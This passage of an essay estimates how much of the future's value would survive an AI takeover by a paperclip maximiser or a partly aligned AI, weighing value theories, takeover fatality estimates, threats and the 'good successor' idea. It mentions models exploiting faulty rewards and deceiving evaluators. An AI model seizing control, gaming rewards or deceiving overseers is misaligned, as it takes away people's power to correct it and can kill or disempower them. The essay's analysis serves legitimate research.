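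The next table applies both methods to a civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems with flourishing, except for a small amount of misery. In the last column, misery can reduce the total value without limit, and each star system's worth of misery subtracts 0.8.

| Star systems' worth of misery | Together | Separately, with a limit on bads | Separately, without a limit on bads |
|---|---|---|---|
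| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | about 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1 | about 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | about 1 | 0.04 | −0.6 |
| 10 | about 1 | 0.0000001 | −7 |
| 1% of all resources | about 1 | about 0 | −8 × 10¹⁹ |

When goods and bads are counted separately, tiny amounts of suffering are decisive because the goods stop adding value long before the bads stop subtracting it. Suffering in one star system out of 10²² is enough to lose 80% of the value. The same fraction of global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

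If people keep one star system and a paperclip maximiser takes the rest, the future is worth 0.8 only if the maximiser's machines hardly suffer. If the machines contain one star system's worth of misery, the future is worth 0, whether we count goods and bads together or separately. With ten star systems' worth of misery, it is worth about −1 if we count together and −0.2 if we count separately with a limit on bads. Sparing a whole galaxy would help if we count together, since its roughly 500 billion star systems could outweigh a lot of misery, but it would hardly help if we count separately, because one flourishing star system already produces most of the possible good.

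### Is there a plausible view on which a small part is enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with both ways of counting. If we count goods and bads together, a tiny addition can greatly change a future's value. Suppose N units of good balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods would then be exactly as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future.

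Setting a limit on how bad a world can be causes another problem, because more suffering hardly changes the value of a world already close to that limit. Someone who counts goods and bads separately could then approve of adding a vast amount of suffering to gain a small amount of good. If they instead count goods and bads together, they could approve of a 50–50 gamble between adding vast suffering and adding just enough good to offset the existing suffering.

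Removing the lower limit avoids these results, but it can make extinction seem better than survival, because a tiny chance of a future worth −10,000 can cancel a very high chance of the best one. That might change if aliens would settle our part of the universe after we died out and would be more likely than us to create a terrible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the least implausible bounded views are perhaps those that count goods and bads separately and set no lower limit. A small part of the universe is enough only on views that count goods and bads together and put a low ceiling on humanity's contribution. They regard these as a narrow and rather implausible group.

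Their objections are serious, but separate counting has consequences that are at least as hard to accept. In the table, a universe of flourishing with one miserable star system is worth 0.2, while a single flourishing star system with no misery is worth 0.8. It would therefore be better to give up the other 10²² star systems than to accept misery in one. Most people who find fanaticism absurd would probably find this absurd too. Also, only one kind of view in the classification makes small futures nearly ideal, but that doesn't make it improbable. Many people are more confident that the common-sense utopia would be close to ideal than in any principle about stochastic dominance.

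The classification also leaves out some views on which quality matters rather than quantity. If only average wellbeing mattered, a small, very happy population could be as good as an enormous one. But the average would include any minds the maximiser created, so a few spared people could not make up for trillions of miserable workers.

### Combining the views

Someone unsure which view is right may want to average them. The simple average of Moorhouse and MacAskill's three views gave the common-sense utopia about 0.53, so on that average a spared solar system would seem to preserve about half of the achievable value. This estimate depends on counting the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views.

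One could instead assume that the views agree on the difference in value between the worst and the best feasible futures, or between the worst one and extinction. One could also give each view the same standard deviation of value across all possible futures. This method, called variance normalisation, requires a probability for each future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing two views at a time. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound treat bads in the same way, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. It scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the other, so we have to multiply every score on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views agree on how much better the ceiling is than extinction, so their scores can stay as they are. Adding up the three views gives:

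best feasible future = 10,000 + 1 + 1 = 10,002

common-sense utopia = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

The utopia's share is now 2.6/10,002, or about 0.00026. The table shows the results of all five methods. For variance normalisation, the assumed probabilities are 1% each for the best and worst futures and 49% each for extinction and the common-sense utopia.

| What is equal on all three views | Combined share of the common-sense utopia |
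|---|---|
| Difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 |
| Difference between the worst and best futures | 0.40 |
| Difference between the worst future and extinction | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of value | 0.20 |
| Nothing; compare two views at a time | 0.00026 |

The share in the first row is about two thousand times the share in the last, even though the moral beliefs are the same in every row. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because these methods' results depend on how large the universe happens to be. They think variance normalisation and the pairwise method are more plausible, and both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures.

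The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a risky one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, the cautious option is worth about 0.53 and the risky one about −333 under the first method. Under the pairwise method, they are worth about 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. Using their own assumptions about probabilities, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options are almost equally good under variance normalisation.

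There is also an argument for giving the unbounded view very little influence. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, we imagine that we don't yet know what the universe is like. A person with an unbounded view would then want the most influence in worlds where far more value can be created than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, and in exchange should accept very little influence here. This would bring the combined share back up towards 0.8. It is therefore hard to put a single number on the value of a spared solar system without also defending a way of comparing moral views.

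### Would a superintelligence leave us any sunlight?

These numbers matter only if the optimiser leaves some resources alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky argues against people who expect it to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives roughly

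(6.4 × 10⁶ / (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light. Leaving a gap for Earth would cost the superintelligence that fraction of its income from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but won't pay for something he doesn't want. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things that cost $77, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, so any particular one would probably not be among them.

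Perhaps people could buy the sunlight. Economists argue that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

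The example compares trading with working alone, not with taking the other country's land. A superintelligence would gain from leaving us the sunlight only if we could use it to make more of what the superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make with the same sunlight. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

A less ambitious machine might stop after collecting a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that companies would find it less profitable than a harder-working one, and would keep building until they had the latter. A less ambitious machine might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. And if even one of a machine's many goals would always benefit from a little more energy, the machine has a reason to collect all the sunlight.

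His conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. He shows that the size of the solar system doesn't protect people from a machine that doesn't care about them. If the machine did care, the size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### How little concern would be enough?

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that an AI with complete power would kill everyone if it neither cared about people nor had any outside incentive to keep them alive. The disagreement is over how likely the AI is to have some small reason to spare them. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by much less than a billionth. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, though probably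 still less than a billionth. Running people as digital copies might take only a trillionth.

Redwood Research puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive of this kind at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay matters a lot to it, if it is racing other AIs, or if it never acts on such a tiny priority, as often happens in human organisations. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%.

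People could also die in the takeover itself, or because the AI wanted to harm them. With these risks included, the essay estimates that a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. It calls these low-effort guesses about a very speculative question. One reader of the essay, who agreed with much of the reasoning, put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought developers who could instil lasting concern for real people would probably also have prevented the takeover.

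Leaving people alive would also have drawbacks for an AI besides the resources they use. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the risk that people might build a competing superintelligence as one reason for killing them. Taking them apart for materials sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt.

The same reader gave an example that shows how an AI could care about keeping people alive without giving them a good future. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to keep everyone alive. But it would never give people a star to use as they liked, because it would lose 990 points by doing so. The people might survive in a shelter while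 the AI used everything else.

The expected share therefore depends on more than whether people survive. If there is a 75% chance that some people survive and they then create a common-sense utopia, the expected share on a low-ceiling view, leaving out any suffering elsewhere, is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. If they instead live in a shelter and achieve a tenth as much, it is 0.06. On a linear view, it is below 10⁻²² in both cases. A true paperclip maximiser gives people no weight, so it would spare them only if somebody made doing so worthwhile.

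### Who could pay for a galaxy?

Redwood Research discusses several possible trading partners for a maximiser. A maximiser that spreads through space may meet aliens who would give it something in return for sparing the people it found on Earth. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate predict each other's choices and each does something the other wants. Only a few trading partners would need to exist, because sparing people takes so few resources. But they would have to care about these particular people, since they could often use the same resources to create other happy lives themselves.

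People could also make a deal with the maximiser before it was strong enough to take everything. Giving up one galaxy would reduce its paperclips by only one 20-billionth, so it should accept any deal that raised its chance of success by a larger proportion. People with a low-ceiling view would get most of what they wanted from that galaxy. But they would need a way to enforce the promise, because a maximiser that no longer needed their cooperation would gain paperclips by breaking it.

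Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes similar bargains between groups of people. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia is close to ideal, while a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy, both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Two groups might also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

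Trade helps much less when both sides have linear views. Each wants to fill every galaxy with its own best arrangement of matter, and a compromise between the two may be worth little to either. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

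If the correct view is linear, its share of value will therefore be close to the share of resources its supporters control before trading. Forethought guesses that if one person in N has suitable altruistic preferences, these people make up about ten in N of everyone with roughly linear preferences. If N is a thousand, they would control about 1% of the resources divided among people with roughly linear preferences. The future would then be worth about 0.01 if the other resources produced nothing of value to them. That is low, but 200 million times what they would get from a single spared galaxy.

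Forethought also suggests giving a small part of the universe to each moral view that is easy to satisfy. If there were a thousand such views and each needed one galaxy, setting aside those galaxies would reduce the achievable value on a linear view by one 20-millionth.

### Threats

The ability to make deals also lets people make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Bob would probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

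Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% as well as possible. On a linear view, if bads weigh as much as goods, the result is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. MacAskill has estimated that, given moral uncertainty, bads should get about four to ten times the weight of goods, which would reduce the value to between 0.95 and 0.89. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the value is −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

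If value has a low ceiling and we count goods and bads together, 1% of all resources going to bads makes almost no difference unless bads weigh very heavily. If we count them separately, it is a disaster, because that 1% is 10²⁰ star systems' worth of suffering. The value would then fall to about 0 if there is a limit on how much bads can count, and far below 0 if there isn't. Forethought thinks that, without threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on every kind of view except linear ones.

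It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up something else of value. How to do this isn't clear, since today's laws forbid blackmail but don't cover every threat that could destroy value. How much prevention is worth also depends on the moral view. If value has a low ceiling and goods and bads are counted separately, people could give up 99% of all galaxies to prevent threats and lose almost no value. On a linear view that gives goods and bads equal weight, they would give up 99% of the achievable value to avoid losing 2%.

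## How would futures steered by people, or by AI with partly human values, compare?

A narrow optimiser may destroy most of the value the future would otherwise have had, or may even add to it. To find out which, we have to estimate how well people would do without the optimiser.

### How good is a future without a catastrophe?

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if people avoid such a loss. To illustrate, he sets the probability of surviving at 80% and the value of flourishing at 10% of that of the best feasible future. If the future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the overall expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

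Ending the risk of catastrophe would raise this from 8% to 10%. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Increasing flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as ending the risk.

If surviving is S and flourishing is F, the gains are:

ending catastrophe risk = (1 − S) × F

perfecting the surviving futures = S × (1 − F)

Perfecting the surviving futures adds more whenever S is greater than F. The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's inputs, and the other two are additional examples.

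| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from ending catastrophe risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |

These inputs are illustrative, although MacAskill says 80% and 10% are close to his own views. According to Forethought, he once put flourishing below 1%, raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and settled on 5–10% after studying them. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 could reasonably put flourishing far higher, which would make the ratio small.

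MacAskill adds that worlds that only just avoid extinction are probably badly coordinated, so they may have worse prospects than other surviving worlds. If the rescued worlds were worth 5% instead of 10%, ending the risk of extinction would add only 1 point.

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his argument. The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody can completely solve either. If some amount of work removed 1% of the catastrophe risk, it would add 0.02 points. The same amount of work on flourishing would add as much if it closed only about 0.03% of the gap between 10% and 100%. But even that may be impossible if nobody knows what leads to a near-best future. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

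*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, argues that improvements need not fade over the centuries, because advanced AI could make some decisions permanent. An AI could use backups to preserve a constitution and enforce it indefinitely. Groups that settle distant stars first might also keep them forever, because attacking across such distances is difficult. According to the essay, this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. If so, people could lock in mediocre values as firmly as a paperclip maximiser would lock in its goal.

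### Would people aim for the best futures?

Forethought explains that near-best futures could be likely even if they are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because people might aim for them. Its example is aeroplanes, which are common even though very few arrangements of metal can fly, because engineers aim for those arrangements. For the same to happen with near-best futures, people would have to agree on what makes a future good and care enough to bring it about.

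People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people can get exactly what they want. A hedonist and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied desires both want to cure diseases. But given enough power, the hedonist might replace people with minds that feel constant bliss and hardly want anything, which the other might consider worse than an ordinary life. Forethought compares this to two people who set off from the same spot. Whichever directions they take, they are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

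The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are limited evidence that values improve over time, because people judge the past by the values they now hold. Almost any history would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. Many improvements also happened because the victims protested, which some victims can't or won't do. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Digital minds wouldn't protest if their designers made them enjoy servitude.

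Superintelligent advisers could resolve some disagreements by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably still buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would rather spend the money on strangers.

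Great wealth could make people more generous. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y the number they spend on doing good. Once they have spent $1 million on themselves, each further dollar adds more to their utility if they give it away. With a fortune of $1 billion, they would give away 99.9%. Real billionaires give away far less. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People may also have selfish or ideological wants that never run out, such as owning ever more galaxies or building ever more shrines.

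Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, the correct view may seem so alien that people don't want to follow it, or even to learn what it is. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

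This is a good reason to doubt that nearly everyone will converge on one exact goal, but a weaker reason to expect bad results, since people could still agree on a great deal. They may also produce some value without aiming at it, because almost any project requires knowledge and engineering. Such byproducts could make a future very good in absolute terms, but people who want something only as a means will produce less of it than people who also value it for its own sake.

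### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This rule makes sense if nearly all futures without such a catastrophe are about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the required assumption Dichotomy: the value of the future is almost certain to be close to either zero or some very high level, whatever people do.

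Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ changes the expected value of the future by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The essay imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0, but make civilisation 5% less valuable forever by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The expected value of the future would change by 0.01K − 0.05K, or −0.04K, but Bostrom's rule would still favour the world government.

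One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. But an immortal dictator could have almost any goal, and could avoid hearing arguments that might change it. A low ceiling on value would also make most surviving futures nearly equal in value, though only if they contained very little suffering.

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is at least a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. Almost any civilisation that chose a different use would then achieve very little of the possible value. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns against inferring such a large gap from the fact that most possible uses are worthless, because people can deliberately make things that are rare among the possibilities. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no arrangement of matter is one.

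The evidence about likely uses is mixed. Sensations such as brightness and loudness increase roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too, so they may vary less than their causes. The essay also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If you prefer the guarantee, you think the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as your own best moments. But you may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, because evolution did not select for making human experience as good as possible. The essay leaves open whether the best uses are so extreme.

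Even if they are, different groups may divide up the universe. If people who put resources to their best use control 30% of them and everyone else produces nothing of value, the future is worth 0.3. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we consider two theories equally likely. On the first, a surviving future is worth either 0 or 1. On the second, its value is equally likely to be anything in between. There is then a 40% chance that it is worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

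These objections also apply to futures steered by AI. An AI that cared partly about human goods could produce a future somewhere between near-perfect and worthless.

### Would people look like paperclip maximisers to one another?

The argument that small errors in an AI's values would ruin the future assumes that goals which agree in familiar situations diverge under extreme optimisation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, points out that this argument is not specific to machines. If it holds for an AI whose values differ slightly from ours, it may also hold for a person whose values do.

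Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating an ideal experience or living in an experience machine. Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy all value, so if careful reflection wouldn't change their minds, he should regard them as paperclip maximisers. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might empty it. Even classical utilitarians could split into groups that favour slightly different kinds of hedonium.

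How much this last disagreement matters depends on how much pleasure each group thinks the other's hedonium contains. If one group thinks the other's version feels nothing, it would value the other's universe at 0. But if each thinks the other's version contains 90% as much pleasure per unit of energy as its own, each would value the other's universe at 0.9, so people can have different ideal futures without finding each other's ideals worthless.

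Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first powerful AIs to have no clearly defined goal. Their minds would be a mess of connected parts, and their final goals would depend on how they resolved the tensions among those parts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflection could lead to any of a vast number of consistent goals. Carlsmith replies that human minds are also a mess, and that reality doesn't correct our goals either.

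People have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. Carlsmith says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough, but he thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser. This seems right, because most people who gained control of the universe would want it to contain conscious beings who enjoy their lives, even if only themselves and their friends. They would disagree about how many such beings to create and what else those beings need. A paperclip maximiser gives these goods no weight. Some people would be exceptions, such as a sadist, who could create a future worse than one full of paperclips.

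Carlsmith also questions whether people should judge one another by what they would do with complete power. Society has never depended on everyone having the same utility function, because laws, checks and balances and competing interests keep any one person from having that much power. The danger from AI is partly that it could upset this balance. Having many AIs instead of one wouldn't solve the problem, since a universe divided among staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers might be hardly better than one full of paperclips. People who care about good futures need enough power to protect them.

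One reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. The comparison works as long as the newcomers trade and obey laws, but it is less reassuring about agents that could take everything.

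### Would an AI trained on human data have alien goals?

The paperclip maximiser may be a misleading picture of the AIs that people are likely to build. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls it a stereotype and suggests, based on a Twitter poll, that it is a major reason many effective altruists expect futures run by unaligned AI to have very little value. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for answers that people like, so AIs may not have the random or alien preferences that people often assume they would have without extraordinary efforts.

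In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. He therefore expects AIs to care about things people can recognise, and mostly about good ones. He described the models of early 2025 as humble, cooperative and kind, and said they lived up to human moral standards better than humans do. He thinks this is because evolution often rewarded selfishness, whereas developers reward models for being nice and can watch them much more closely.

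Davidson supports this with an account of how models are trained, not with measurements of their values. Rewarding a model for kind answers may teach it only to appear kind. He acknowledges that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AIs for tricking people into overrating the AIs' work.

He also expects training to change as developers run out of internet text. Future models may spend most of their later training on games, software engineering and research tasks, where a program scores the results. This could produce drives such as making progress every minute, keeping code well organised and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI that used whole galaxies to satisfy these drives might create almost nothing that people value. The 2025 experiments in which language models exploited faulty rewards make this worry more credible, but cheating on a coding task doesn't show what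 a model would do with unlimited resources.

Davidson guesses that such AIs would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value, because some of their training would have taught them to care about people. On a linear view, the future's value depends on how much they care. Suppose an AI spends 20% of its resources on good lives, with a value-efficiency of 30%, and the rest on worthless projects. Its future is worth 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, which is within MacAskill's range of 5–10% for futures that avoid catastrophe. If it spends only 0.1% on good lives, its future is worth 0.03%.

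Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. One of their arguments, as summarised in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of their book, is that the vast majority of goals an AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival, so we should expect AI to be bad for us. The critic thinks this argument has some merit but doesn't justify their confidence, because developers might first create AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive and then have those agents solve the remaining problems.

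As with the argument about cars, showing that an outcome is possible doesn't show that it is likely. Developers try to train AI to have good goals, just as car makers try to build cars that work. Yudkowsky's point about reality is a better reason for pessimism, because developers can't safely test how an AI would behave if nobody could stop it, whereas a car maker can test its cars on the road.

### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

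An AI that doesn't try to do what its developers want might still do something worthwhile with the universe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, examined this possibility in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later discussed. He calls an AI a good successor if giving it control is at least as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. A good successor must therefore produce at least 90% of the value that an aligned AI would. If an aligned AI's future were worth 0.1 on the scale used here, a good successor's would have to be worth at least 0.09.

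Many people are inclined to be happy for AIs whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxies maximising profit, or some strange descendant of profit, might create nothing of moral value. He also distinguishes whether an AI has good experiences from whether it wants good things. Its experiences are a reason to treat it well, but its preferences will have far more influence on the long-term future. People could easily confuse the two if developers made an AI that was very good at winning sympathy.

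Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, which he admits is implausible, developers simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world, but a simulated copy of it might receive another. That seems better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

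Selfish civilisations would undermine the arrangement by accepting new worlds while keeping their old ones. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and handing over control only if it would do the same for others. Commenters objected that predicting how aliens would behave could be as hard as aligning an AI. The example shows at most that an AI with an unfamiliar origin could be a good successor, but a system trained to complete tasks may have little in common with an evolved civilisation. Christiano prefers aligned AI even to a successor that is probably good, because people could then think for longer before making an irreversible choice.

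### Would a human dictator be better than an AI?

Advanced AI might also allow one person or a small group to take over the world. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than this. The two are hard to compare because an AI or a person who seizes power is unlikely to be typical.

Davidson's high opinion of the average AI doesn't settle whether an AI or a person who seized power would create the better future. He thinks that AI values are more uncertain than human ones, so an AI that takes over could be much worse than average. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of AIs would create a future worth 0.5 and the other 20% one worth nothing, while 90% of people would create a future worth 0.3 and the other 10% one worth 0.1. The average would be 0.4 for AIs and 0.28 for people. But if only the worst of each would seize power, the AI's future would be worth 0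 and the person's 0.1.

He replies that willingness to seize power depends less on one's goals than on whether one respects laws and other people's freedom. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to stop it from pursuing them by force. If half of the AIs that took over came from the worst group and the other half were chosen at random, their futures would be worth 0.2 on average, compared with 0.1 for the human dictator's.

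Davidson also expects human dictators to be unusually narcissistic or callous, and more likely than AIs to cause suffering out of revenge or sadism. But a secure and immensely rich dictator would have less reason to harm people. Davidson thinks an AI capable of taking over would avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats, but a dictator who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

In LessWrong's discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter said that several people had earlier concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover. Much depends on which AI or which person takes over. Almost any dictator who wanted company would produce a better future than a paperclip maximiser, but an AI that sincerely cared about people could easily produce a better one than a cruel dictator.

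### What do the published estimates imply?

Few people have put numbers on how much value a misaligned AI would produce. Redwood Research expects a misaligned takeover to make the future much worse even if people survive, but doesn't estimate how much worse. Christiano guessed in 2018 that what an unaligned AI would do for its own reasons might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He added that further thought could change this to 0% or to more than 90%. In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation.

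The interview figure is an average that includes futures where alignment succeeds, so it doesn't estimate what a misaligned AI's future would be worth. If such a future keeps 25% of the value, an average loss of 10–20% implies that alignment has about a 13–27% chance of failing (0.1/0.75 to 0.2/0.75). Christiano made the two guesses three years apart and may not have meant them to fit together.

Christiano's 25% would also slightly reduce the gain from preventing catastrophe in MacAskill's arithmetic. Suppose that surviving futures are worth 0.1, that a misaligned AI would achieve a quarter of that, and that every catastrophe is an AI takeover. Ending the 20% risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.025), or 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.

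The gap between futures steered by people and by AI depends largely on who would reach similar values after reflection. Forethought describes three possibilities: almost nobody converges; people converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens; or many people, AIs and aliens all converge. Forethought is sceptical of the second, which many people believe, because it doubts that shared human preferences are specific enough to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If the arguments or experiences themselves lead people to the same values, they might lead AIs and aliens there too.

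The values and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Who converges | Probability | People's future | Misaligned AI's future | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 45% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Only people | 10% | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| People, AIs and aliens | 45% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.045 |

On these assumptions, losing control to a misaligned AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.095, and more than half of that loss comes from a possibility that is only 10% likely. A true paperclip maximiser would never change its goal, so it would produce almost no value in any row, and losing control to it would reduce the expected value by about 0.275.
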